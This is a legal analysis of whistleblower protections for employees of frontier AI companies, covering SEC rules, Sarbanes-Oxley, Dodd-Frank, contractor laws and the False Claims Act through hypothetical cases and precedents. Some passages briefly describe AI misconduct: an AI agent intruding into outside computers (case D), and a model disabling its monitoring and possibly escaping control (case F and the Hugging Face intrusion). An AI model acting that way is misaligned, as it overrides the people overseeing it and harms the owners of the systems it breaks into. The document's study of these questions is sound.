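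Anthropic has partly protected itself against this type of claim. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomous AI can do unintentionally, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), and it described a September 2025 episode in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool to attack about 30 targets. An employee reporting those events would have to show that the company left out something important about them. She would have more to report if she knew of a serious incident of a kind the company had described only as possible.

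The long list of warnings also helps the employee show materiality. A company that has warned investors that a safety incident "could adversely affect our business" will struggle to argue that investors would not have cared about one. More precise disclosures are also easier for an insider to check. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue over nine months came from customers who had broken its usage policy or terms. An employee who had seen a much higher internal estimate could report that to the SEC without making any argument about existential risk.

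### Facebook and Twitter

Two employees of social media companies have tried to turn worries about public harm into securities complaints. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. Her lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit, filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. Each contrasted what Facebook had told the public with the company's own research.

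One of Haugen's complaints, for example, concerned hate speech. Facebook had said that its systems caught more than 90% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, while its researchers had estimated that it removed only 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures could be accurate, but a reader who saw only the first might conclude that little hate speech was left. Haugen's lawyers called the 90% figure misleading to investors. Facebook replied that the best measure was how often users saw hate speech, which it said was rare. Other complaints concerned human trafficking, Facebook's role in the run-up to the attack on the U.S. Capitol, and internal research that found Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

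Twitter dismissed its head of security, the well-known hacker Peiter Zatko, in January 2022. That July he complained to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. He alleged that about half of Twitter's employees had access to sensitive systems, that about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software, and that executives had misled the board, regulators and investors about these problems. Twitter called his account false and said it had fired him for poor performance. His position was close to that of the employee in case C, except that Twitter had made specific promises about security to the FTC in a 2011 settlement.

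The SEC has announced no case based on either set of complaints. As with OpenAI's contracts, that doesn't show that they lacked merit. Zatko's complaints lost some of their importance in October 2022, when Elon Musk bought Twitter and took it private. Haugen's had more effect outside the SEC. She testified in the Senate, and in 2023 dozens of state attorneys general sued Meta over harm to young users, mainly under consumer-protection law. Much of that influence came from her giving documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and Congress, which Rule 21F-17 does not protect.

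### Awards for reporting to the SEC

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when sanctions in a case exceed $1 million. The whistleblower must come forward voluntarily, before the SEC asks her about the matter, and provide original information that leads to a successful case. She may stay anonymous if a lawyer files the report for her, though the SEC must learn who she is before it pays. Protection from dismissal depends on separate provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts.

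The size of her award depends partly on her conduct, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The agency can pay more to someone who helps its staff understand complicated evidence, as a specialist in model evaluation could, or who first used the company's internal reporting system. It can pay less to someone who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it, and it cut eight awards for delay in fiscal year 2025. If the maximum award would be $5 million or less, the SEC presumes she will get the full 30%.

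| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | Tips | People given awards | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 48 | more than $60 million |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | 65 | more than $158 million |

The number of tips is a poor guide to a serious whistleblower's chances, because two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips. The award money is also unevenly distributed. In April 2026, one whistleblower who had reported misleading disclosures to investors received more than $50 million, nearly a third of the year's total, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026). Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, published by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still thought the agency was less generous than in its years of very large awards.

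Future awards may shrink because the SEC is winning less money in its cases. It obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, the lowest total in decades, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Cases about AI claims have been small. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for misdescribing how they used AI, and the former chief executive of GenesisAI agreed to a $50,000 penalty and $50,000 in repayment. A tip that led to any of these cases would have earned nothing, because the SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. A false claim by a company that had raised billions of dollars could lead to a much larger penalty.

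### What the SEC is looking for in 2026

The SEC brought no cases about AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September. One was the GenesisAI case, and in the other two the SEC accused two groups of stealing from small investors with made-up AI trading systems. One of these groups advertised trading signals with 98% accuracy. None of the three cases involved safety or a company that trains its own frontier models.

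On 30 October Woodcock told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information", he said (CNA, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). His words are broad enough to include safety, but he was speaking after a sharp fall in technology shares, amid worries that AI companies were investing in their own customers and spending more than they could earn back. National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus as the Limits of AI Bubble* (2026) also focused on finances, advising companies to look less at whether they had exaggerated their use of AI and more at whether they had explained their spending.

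The agency also seems less inclined to take on large companies. It brought 235 stand-alone cases in fiscal 2026, down from 303 the year before, and fewer than 7% were against public companies or their subsidiaries, the lowest share since at least fiscal 2013. In November 2025 it dropped what remained of the SolarWinds case, including the Security Statement claim that the judge had allowed to go ahead. An employee with evidence like case B's would be asking the SEC to bring a kind of case it has lately brought less often.

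### Danger to the public as a loss to investors

Even a successful complaint shifts attention from the danger to its financial effects. Before Anthropic filed, the online publication The State of AI objected that risk disclosure assumes the worst outcome is financial, and predicted that the company's lawyers would translate catastrophe into more familiar terms. They did much of this in the filing, which warned that Anthropic's models might develop too fast for adequate safeguards, then listed the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm that could hurt its business. A tester who fears that a model will help someone cause an epidemic must likewise explain how this would affect the share price, which leaves less room in her report for the danger itself.

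She must also send it to an agency whose lawyers and accountants have no particular knowledge of biological weapons. Its Enforcement Division set up an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics in fiscal 2026, but despite the name, the office's staff may not be able to judge a model evaluation.

The SEC needs less technical expertise to bring a case about a false statement. In case B, it has to compare what the company said with what its testers wrote, then show that investors would have cared about the difference and that the speaker knew or should have known the statement was false. It doesn't have to decide how dangerous the model is. The SEC brings the same kind of case over drug trials without running any trials itself. It may also share a whistleblower's information with the Justice Department while keeping her identity confidential, so her report can reach prosecutors who can consider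 other crimes.

This reply works for case B, and for case E if the company said it had run a test it skipped. It does little for cases A and F, where the danger is just as serious but the company may have made no false statement. Even in case B, the SEC can fine the company and make it correct what it told investors, but it cannot take the model off the market.

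## Protection from retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts

If an employee loses her job for telling the SEC about a false safety claim, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 give her a right to sue, which Rule 21F-17 does not. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after accounting fraud destroyed Enron, an energy company. In August 2001 an Enron vice president, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman about the accounts, and within days the company's outside lawyers advised it that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley created a federal protection for employees of public companies in every state.

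### Which companies Sarbanes-Oxley covers

Section 806 applies to companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. It also covers any subsidiary or affiliate whose finances appear in a public company's consolidated accounts (Labor Department, *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*). Congress added subsidiaries in 2010. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that before then, the Labor Department, which handles these claims, had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Without that change, an engineer at Google DeepMind or xAI might have met the same objection.

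At the start of 2026, section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected staff at Google, Meta and Microsoft but not at Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. It began to cover xAI's staff when SpaceX listed in June. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, as The Tech Portal reported, which leaves OpenAI as the only one of the six companies whose staff are not covered.

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft registration for a share offering to the SEC in June, about a week after Anthropic disclosed its own plans, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). The draft doesn't make OpenAI a public company. Section 806 will cover its staff once the registration takes effect, normally just before trading starts. A company must also register if more than 2,000 people hold its shares directly, though shares that employees received as pay generally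 don't count.

An employee's protection at a newly listed company can depend on when she was fired. If Anthropic had fired an employee in October 2026 for making a report, she would have no claim under section 806, because the company was still private. An employee who made the same report in October but was fired in December has a better argument, because the statute forbids the dismissal and applied to Anthropic by then. Her report would still have to concern one of the violations the statute lists, but a private company can commit several of them.

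Section 806 doesn't cover employees who work abroad. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a claim by a Morgan Stanley employee in Hong Kong, even though the bank is an American public company. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so much of its staff would probably have to rely on British law.

### What she must report, and to whom

The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct she reports falls into one of six categories:

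- mail fraud, a scheme to obtain money or property by deception that uses the post or a private courier;
- wire fraud, the same kind of scheme using electronic communications;
- bank fraud;
- securities fraud under the federal criminal code;
- a breach of any SEC rule or regulation;
- a breach of any federal law relating to fraud against shareholders.

The categories of misconduct that Sarbanes-Oxley covers do not include danger to the public, computer intrusion or breaches of weapons law. For employees of frontier AI companies, the most useful categories are wire fraud and violations of SEC rules.

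The category of SEC rules can protect an employee who has seen no fraud. In case A, an Anthropic or Google employee who reasonably believed that the company's silence about the test result broke Item 105, the rule on disclosing material risks, could report it and stay protected even if the SEC later disagreed. In case C, she could cite Item 106, which since 2023 has required public companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks. If the company's description was nothing like the way it guarded its model weights, she could report a breach of that rule.

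Case D is harder, because the AI agent broke into someone else's computers. The SEC's rule on reporting cyber incidents covers threats to the company's own systems and data, so an intrusion elsewhere would not usually trigger it. She would need to show that the company had hidden a material risk from investors.

The federal appeals court that covers California also reads the category literally. In 2019 it held that the category includes the SEC's rules but not the statutes that the agency enforces. It set aside the section 806 verdict won by Sanford Wadler, the former general counsel of Bio-Rad, a medical equipment company, because he had reported possible bribery in China and the bribery law he relied on was a statute.

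Section 806 gives an employee a wider choice of recipients. It protects a report to any federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, to a member or committee of Congress, to her supervisor, or to anyone at the company with authority to investigate or stop misconduct. She could take the facts in case B to the FBI instead of the SEC, or raise them only with her manager. Most people raise a concern at work before they consider going to the government, and section 806 protects them from that first report.

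The Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't protect leaks to the press. Boeing dismissed two auditors in 2007 for talking to a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in its financial controls, and in 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them because the press isn't among the recipients listed in the Act. Reporting a concern in a large internal chat channel is also risky, because even if a supervisor reads the message, the company can argue that the employee was complaining to colleagues.

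### Fire safety and drug trials

*Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014) is the clearest example of how hard it can be to invoke section 806 after reporting a danger. Christian Nielsen managed fire-safety engineers for a Middle Eastern arm of AECOM, a publicly traded engineering company. He told his superiors that a colleague was marking fire-safety designs as reviewed without proper review. After the company dismissed him, he argued that he had reported shareholder fraud, because unsafe designs exposed AECOM to serious financial risk.

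The federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim. It agreed that an employee doesn't need to prove a fraud or describe one with legal precision, but held that no reasonable person in Nielsen's position could have believed these facts amounted to shareholder fraud. He had not explained how the designs misled investors, and a few drawings were a small matter for a company of AECOM's size.

An AI tester could easily make the same argument, telling her manager that a model is dangerous, that a disaster would expose the company to ruinous lawsuits, and that shareholders therefore ought to know. A court could reject her argument as it did Nielsen's. Hers is stronger in one respect, because a flagship model may account for much of a frontier AI company's revenue, but a danger to shareholders doesn't by itself show that the company deceived them.

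Wire fraud offers a way around this problem. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board considered the claims of two employees who had reported that staff at Parexel, which ran clinical trials for drug makers, were recording false times for samples taken from trial participants. Parexel argued that this had nothing to do with its shareholders. The Board held that Sarbanes-Oxley lists mail and wire fraud separately, so an employee who reports either doesn't have to connect it to shareholders. It also held that the employee doesn't have to show each element of the crime.

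A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion in *Lockheed Martin v. Administrative Review Board* (2013). Andrea Brown, a communications director at Lockheed, had reported that a vice president was using a pen-pal programme for soldiers to start sexual relationships and passing some of the costs on to the government. Although no investor had lost anything, the court held that Brown had reported suspected mail and wire fraud and upheld the award in her favour.

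This reading helps a great deal in case B. If the company told customers that the model had passed its safety tests, and they paid for access partly because of that, the employee can report a scheme to get customers' money by deception, without discussing the share price. The Supreme Court strengthened this theory in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which held that a lie used to obtain a contract can be wire fraud even if the victim gets what it paid for. In case E, she could report the same kind of scheme if the company had sold its model with a promise to run the test it skipped.

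The company can still deny that customers cared about the test. It can also point out that the court that decided *Lockheed* covers Colorado and neighbouring states, not California. Judges in San Francisco may find the Board's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. None of this helps the employee in case F, where the company has deceived nobody.

### Proving retaliation

The employee must file a complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates these cases, within 180 days of learning that the company has punished her. An Anthropic employee who received notice of dismissal on 1 December 2026 would have until the end of May 2027. The 180 days start when she hears of the decision, even if she stays on the payroll for months afterward. She can lose the claim if her lawyers spend that time negotiating severance.

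If the Department of Labor has not reached a final decision 180 days after an employee files a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, she can start again in federal court and ask for a jury. The company cannot force her into private arbitration, and she cannot sign away these rights in an employment contract.

She then has to show four things:

- She made a protected disclosure.
- The company knew about it or suspected it.
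- The company punished her.
- The disclosure was a contributing factor in the punishment.

If the employee succeeds, the company loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without her report. This is much easier for her than the usual rule, under which she must prove that the company's stated reason was false.

The Supreme Court confirmed the test in *Murray v. UBS* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage securities at the Swiss bank UBS. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to make his reports more favourable to their business, and UBS dismissed him soon afterward. A jury awarded him about $900,000. The appeals court in New York threw out the verdict because the judge had not required Murray to prove that UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously held that section 806 requires no such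 proof.

Claims can also take many years. In February 2025, thirteen years after Murray lost his job, the same appeals court threw out the verdict again because the judge had told jurors to count anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. An employee doesn't have to prove a retaliatory motive, but her report must actually have contributed to the decision.

Many AI employees will have less trouble proving that a report contributed to retaliation than showing that the law covers its subject. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI said it was firing him, rather than giving him a warning, because of a memo he had sent the board about weak protection against foreign theft. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. If his account is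 right, the memo was a contributing factor. But OpenAI was a private company, and poor security against spies is not one of the six categories that Sarbanes-Oxley covers.

An employee who wins a Section 806 claim can get her job back with the same seniority, along with back pay, interest, legal fees and compensation for other losses, which several appeals courts have read to include emotional distress. Punitive damages aren't available. At an AI company the largest loss may be equity, and Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled. Lost shares are easier to value if the company is publicly traded.

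### Baig v. Meta

Attaullah Baig's suit against Meta is the closest current test of how section 806 treats a technical safety concern. Baig, who became WhatsApp's head of security in 2021, came to believe that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that attackers were taking over 100,000 users' accounts a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing (1)*. He thought this broke an FTC order under which Meta had paid a $5 billion penalty. His lawyers accuse Meta of two years of escalating retaliation, including lower performance ratings and micromanagement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*. Meta dismissed him in February 2025, soon after he told chief executive Mark Zuckerberg that he had reported the company to the SEC. Meta has said that he performed poorly and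 that his claims are distorted.

Baig first took his claim to the Labor Department, whose investigators rejected it. He then filed his *Complaint for Violations of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2025) in federal court in San Francisco. It named the company, Zuckerberg and four other managers, because section 806 also bars a public company's officers and employees from retaliating.

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the complaint but let him try again. She found that he had not alleged enough facts to show that he reported a breach of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules or the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit (1)* (2026). His reports also had too little to do with Meta's internal accounting controls, according to Kim's *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit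 For Now* (2026). An employee in case C could lose for the same reasons if she wrote only about poor security.

After Baig rewrote the complaint, the court let part of it go ahead in September, accepting that he might have engaged in protected activity when he reported breaches of SEC rules (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). Meta then argued that the managers responsible had not known about those reports. On 27 November the judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face the claim, because Baig had plausibly alleged that the executives knew of or suspected his reports that Meta was misleading investors about its privacy programme (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*).

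That ruling only allows the case to continue. Baig must still prove what he reported and why Meta dismissed him, and it took him nearly two years and four versions of his complaint to get this far. His case also suggests that a tester's original report should identify the company's statement, the people who received it and the test result that contradicts it. A lawyer can describe the report more fully in a later complaint but cannot add something the tester never told anyone.

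### Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act offers whistleblowers more money and more time to bring a retaliation claim than Sarbanes-Oxley does, but only if they report to the SEC. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a Dodd-Frank claim by Paul Somers, whom a data-centre company had dismissed after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. The Court relied on the act's definition of a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC. Somers had also missed the 180-day deadline for a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley.

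Under the SEC's rules, Dodd-Frank protects an employee from retaliation only if she reported to the SEC in writing before the retaliation happened. It can then protect her even if the company doesn't know about that report and fires her for raising the same problem with her manager. An employee who plans to confront her managers about a false safety claim therefore has good reason to file with the SEC first.

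| | Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Public companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and some contractors | Any employer, on the statute's wording |
| Subject of the report | Any of the six categories | A possible securities violation |
| Recipient | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC, in writing |
| Time limit | 180 days, at the Labor Department | Usually six years, in federal court |
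| Back pay | The amount lost | Double the amount lost |
| Forced arbitration | Not allowed | Allowed, according to two appeals courts |

The difference in which employers the two acts cover matters most at OpenAI. The Center for AI Policy's warning to staff at private AI companies is generally right about section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, but Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation applies to an "employer" and doesn't mention public companies. The SEC first brought a retaliation case under Dodd-Frank in 2014, against Paradigm Capital Management, a private hedge fund adviser that had sidelined its head trader after he reported improper trades. Paradigm paid $2.2 million to settle the charges over the retaliation and the trades.

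An OpenAI employee who told the SEC in writing that the company had lied to investors about a safety test would therefore have a good argument for protection. The SEC can enforce the ban on retaliation itself, as it did against Paradigm, or she can sue. If she had signed an arbitration agreement, she would probably have to take her claim to an arbitrator, usually in a hearing closed to the public.

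### OpenAI as a contractor

Section 806 also forbids a public company's "contractor" to retaliate, and OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft and other public companies. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the section protects a contractor's own employees. The two plaintiffs worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were public but had no employees, so a law covering only the funds' own staff would have protected nobody.

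Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her *Lawson* dissent that the ruling might let a babysitter bring a federal case against a parent who worked for Walmart. The majority said it didn't have to decide how far the protection went, and lower courts have since kept it narrow. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), an employee of a private company reported that it was overcharging Merck, a public drug company. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed his claim, reading *Lawson* as protecting only people who report fraud by a public company or by a contractor acting for it, not fraud against one.

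That distinction would defeat most OpenAI employees' claims. A report that OpenAI had misled its own investors or customers would look like *Gibney*, even if Microsoft were one of the customers. An employee's case would be closer to *Lawson* if Microsoft had told its shareholders that the models it resells were safe, using test results that OpenAI's staff had falsified for that purpose. Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI wouldn't help her. The rule on affiliates applies only if the affiliate's finances are included in the public company's consolidated accounts, and Microsoft has not included OpenAI's.

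*Lawson* may do more for people who test models from outside. Developers often ask independent organisations to evaluate a model before release, and if the developer is publicly traded, an evaluator's employee could claim to work for the developer's contractor. But according to Gitau and colleagues, evaluators often work under partnerships rather than paid contracts. It is uncertain whether an unpaid partner is a contractor under section 806. Even if it is, the employee would be protected only for reporting misconduct in one of the six categories, such as the developer misdescribing her results to investors.

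Another provision of Sarbanes-Oxley applies whether or not the company is public. Section 1107 makes it a crime to retaliate against anyone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. The maximum sentence is ten years. Computer intrusion is a federal offence, so the section could apply in case D. But only a prosecutor can bring the charge, and a conviction would not by itself give the employee her job back.

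## Laws protecting employees of government contractors

Section 806 doesn't cover OpenAI's staff, but OpenAI sells its models to the federal government, as do Anthropic, Google and xAI. Congress has separately protected employees of government contractors from retaliation, and unlike securities law, this protection can cover a report of serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. The much older False Claims Act applies to companies that lie to the government to get money from it.

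### What the companies sell to the government

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and that work led to the military's AI tools on classified networks.

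Anthropic has since lost its military business. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its products removed from military systems within 180 days. A federal judge in California set aside one version of the designation in August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, made under a broader statute, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The exclusion remains in force, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to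 do so.

The exclusion covers only Defense Department work. On 27 October Anthropic signed a new agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). Anthropic is therefore still a federal contractor.

### Sections 4712 and 4701

Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code (Public Contracts) protects employees of companies that hold federal contracts or grants. Section 4701 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) is nearly identical but covers Defense Department and NASA contracts and grants. Both also protect employees of subcontractors, so they probably cover employees of a company that sells its model to the government through a reseller. Neither section requires the company to be publicly traded or the employee to work on the government contract.

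A company could argue that section 4701 doesn't protect its employees. The section defines a contractor as a person "awarded a contract with an agency". When the Defense Department announced OpenAI's award, it named a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and called the deal an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement that is exempt from most procurement law. OpenAI could say that this agreement wasn't a contract under section 4701, or that a safety researcher on the parent company's payroll doesn't work for the contractor. The researcher could reply that the parent is a subcontractor because it supplies the model. If OpenAI also sells to civilian agencies under ordinary contracts, she has a second claim under section 4712, and OpenAI couldn't object that those agreements aren't contracts.

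Both sections protect reports to the same people:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an inspector general, the official who investigates fraud and misconduct at an agency;
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress;
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract;
- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
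- a court or grand jury;
- someone at the company whose responsibilities include investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct.

Section 806 always protects a report to a supervisor, but the contractor law protects one only if dealing with misconduct is part of the supervisor's job. Nor does it protect a report to a pandemic expert at a health agency unless she helps to manage the contract. The Energy Department has a more useful rule for contractors at its own sites, which include the nuclear weapons laboratories. Under eCFR's *Protected conduct*, their employees may report a danger to any official of the department.

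An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, compared with 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley. The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate, and the head of the agency then has 30 days to decide. The agency can order the company to give the employee her job back and pay her lost wages, other compensation and legal costs. If the agency refuses, or has not acted within 210 days of the complaint, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She has to prove no more than she would under section 806. No employment contract can waive these rights, although the federal appeals court that covers Texas held in 2020 that a company can send a section 4712 claim to private arbitration.

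The ban on retaliation applies even when a federal official asks for it, unless the official has the authority to order the punishment and leaves the company no choice. This matters because an agency may badly want the model it is buying. The head of that agency also makes the first ruling on the employee's complaint, so the employee's right to go to court afterward is important.

Neither section protects an employee who reports on an intelligence agency's activities, or on something she learned while working for one. A separate statute protects these employees, but it covers reports to fewer recipients and gives employees no right to sue. Section 4712 also does not give anyone the right to disclose classified information. A researcher who learned of a problem while working on a classified network should get legal advice before she reports it to anyone.

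### A danger with no law broken

Section 4712 protects disclosures of evidence of gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant, gross waste of federal funds, an abuse of authority or violation of law related to a contract or grant, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Only the danger category does not refer to contracts, grants or federal money. Section 4701 makes this separation clearer by putting danger in its own subparagraph, after two about Defense Department and NASA contracts.

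Courts usually assume that Congress acted on purpose when it put a condition on some items in a list and omitted it from another. On that reading, the danger need not relate to what the government bought. The company only has to be a contractor, and the employee only has to report the danger to one of the recipients the statute lists.

A company would answer that both sections exist to protect the government's purchases. Complaints under section 4712 go to the inspector general of the "agency involved", and it is hard to see how an agency is involved in a danger unrelated to anything it bought. The literal reading would also give the United States a general safety whistleblower law covering every company with a federal contract, which Congress has never openly debated. The employee has the stronger textual argument, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question. It is safer for her to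 explain in her report how the danger affects the contract, if it does, than to rely on winning that argument.

The danger must also be "substantial and specific". Gitau and colleagues point out that the same phrase appears in the Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees, so courts have decades of decisions on its meaning. In a 2008 case about the chief of the U.S. Park Police, who had said publicly that she had too few officers, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

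### Cases A and F at a government contractor

Suppose the company in case A, which has kept quiet about a model's help with biological weapons, sells the model to both federal agencies and the public. The employee doesn't need to show a misleading statement or a duty to disclose, which securities law required.

The potential harm is as serious as any, and it could happen soon because the model is already on sale. The company would dispute how likely it is, arguing that its safeguards block such requests or that an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. The employee's position is much stronger if the testers got the dangerous answers with the safeguards on.

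If a court required a connection with the contract, she could argue that the agencies had bought the dangerous product itself. The company would reply that the danger comes from members of the public and would be the same if no agency had bought the model. Her safest course is to report to the inspector general of an agency that uses the model, identify the contract, and explain that the agency is paying for a model whose developer has withheld a serious test result.

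The model in case F, which may be beyond its developers' control, is unreleased, so no agency has bought it. If the danger must relate to a contract, the employee probably has no protection unless the company plans to supply the model to an agency or is using it on government work. If the literal reading is right, it is enough that her employer is a contractor.

The employee must still show that the danger is specific. A belief that more capable models will one day escape human control is too remote. The danger is more specific if she has logs of a particular model disabling its monitoring and knows that the company will give that model internet access next week. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 also makes it harder for a company to dismiss an escape as speculation.

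Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggested loosening this requirement so that an employee would need only a reasonable belief that her disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The suggestion was for a future in which the government runs the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. The change would protect the researcher in case F on much weaker evidence, but Congress would have to amend the law.

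Case C fits the danger provision less well than either of the other cases, because the theft of model weights by a foreign state primarily threatens national security, and the provision covers only public health and safety. The federal AI whistleblower bill lists national security separately from these. For now, an employee in case C would have to explain how the thieves could use the weights to harm the public, or show that the company had broken a security requirement in its contract.

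### False claims for payment

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after suppliers cheated the Union army. The act applies to anyone who knowingly asks the federal government for money on false grounds, or who uses a false statement to get such a request paid. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A violator owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. A claim can arise "under a contract or otherwise", so the act would apply to false claims under OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon even if that agreement was not technically a contract.

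*Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) is the leading case on when failing to meet a requirement makes a claim false. A teenager in Massachusetts died after a reaction to a drug that staff at a mental health clinic had prescribed. Her parents learned that many of the staff were unlicensed and unsupervised, and sued over the clinic's bills to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a bill can be a misleading half-truth if it describes a specific service but omits the company's failure to meet an important requirement for providing it.

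The Court also set a demanding standard for materiality. A requirement is not material merely because the government could have refused to pay or because the contract calls it a condition of payment. If the government knew the contractor had not complied and paid anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. Materiality here depends on what would have mattered to the agency paying the bill, whereas in securities law it depends on what would matter to an investor.

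A whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf files her complaint under seal, which keeps it secret even from the company while the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case. She normally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department takes over, or 25% to 30% if she proceeds alone and wins. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that these private suits violate the Constitution. That decision doesn't bind other courts, and the federal appeals court that covers California upheld such suits in 1993.

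The amount a suit can recover depends partly on the price of the model. When an agency paid Anthropic $1 per user, damages of three times its loss would have been almost nothing, and only the penalties could have been substantial. Under the new agreement, agencies pay for what they use, so the potential damages and the whistleblower's share will grow with government use.

### Case B and the cybersecurity settlements

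If the company in case B told an agency that its model had passed its safety tests, an employee who had contrary results might have a false claim to report. Her claim would be strongest if the contract required the tests, or if the company had made the statement to win the contract, because then every later invoice could be false. If the company made the statement only in a blog post that no federal buyer relied on, her claim would be very weak.

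No False Claims Act settlement over the safety of a frontier model has become public. The closest precedents concern cybersecurity, where employees have brought several successful suits:

| Company | Settled | Alleged falsehood | Settlement | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | It met the cybersecurity rules in its contracts | $9 million | $2.61 million |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | Its security score was 104 | $4.6 million | $851,000 |
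| Illumina | 2025 | Its gene-sequencing systems met security standards | $9.8 million | $1.9 million |

MORSECORP, a defence contractor, is the closest to case B. It reported a score of 104 out of 110 for complying with a federal security standard. An outside consultant later put the score at –142, and the company took almost a year to correct the figure. An AI company that reported a reassuring test result to an agency and withheld a worse one would be doing much the same thing. The Illumina settlement concerned flaws in a commercial product, and the Justice Department maintained that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the flaws.

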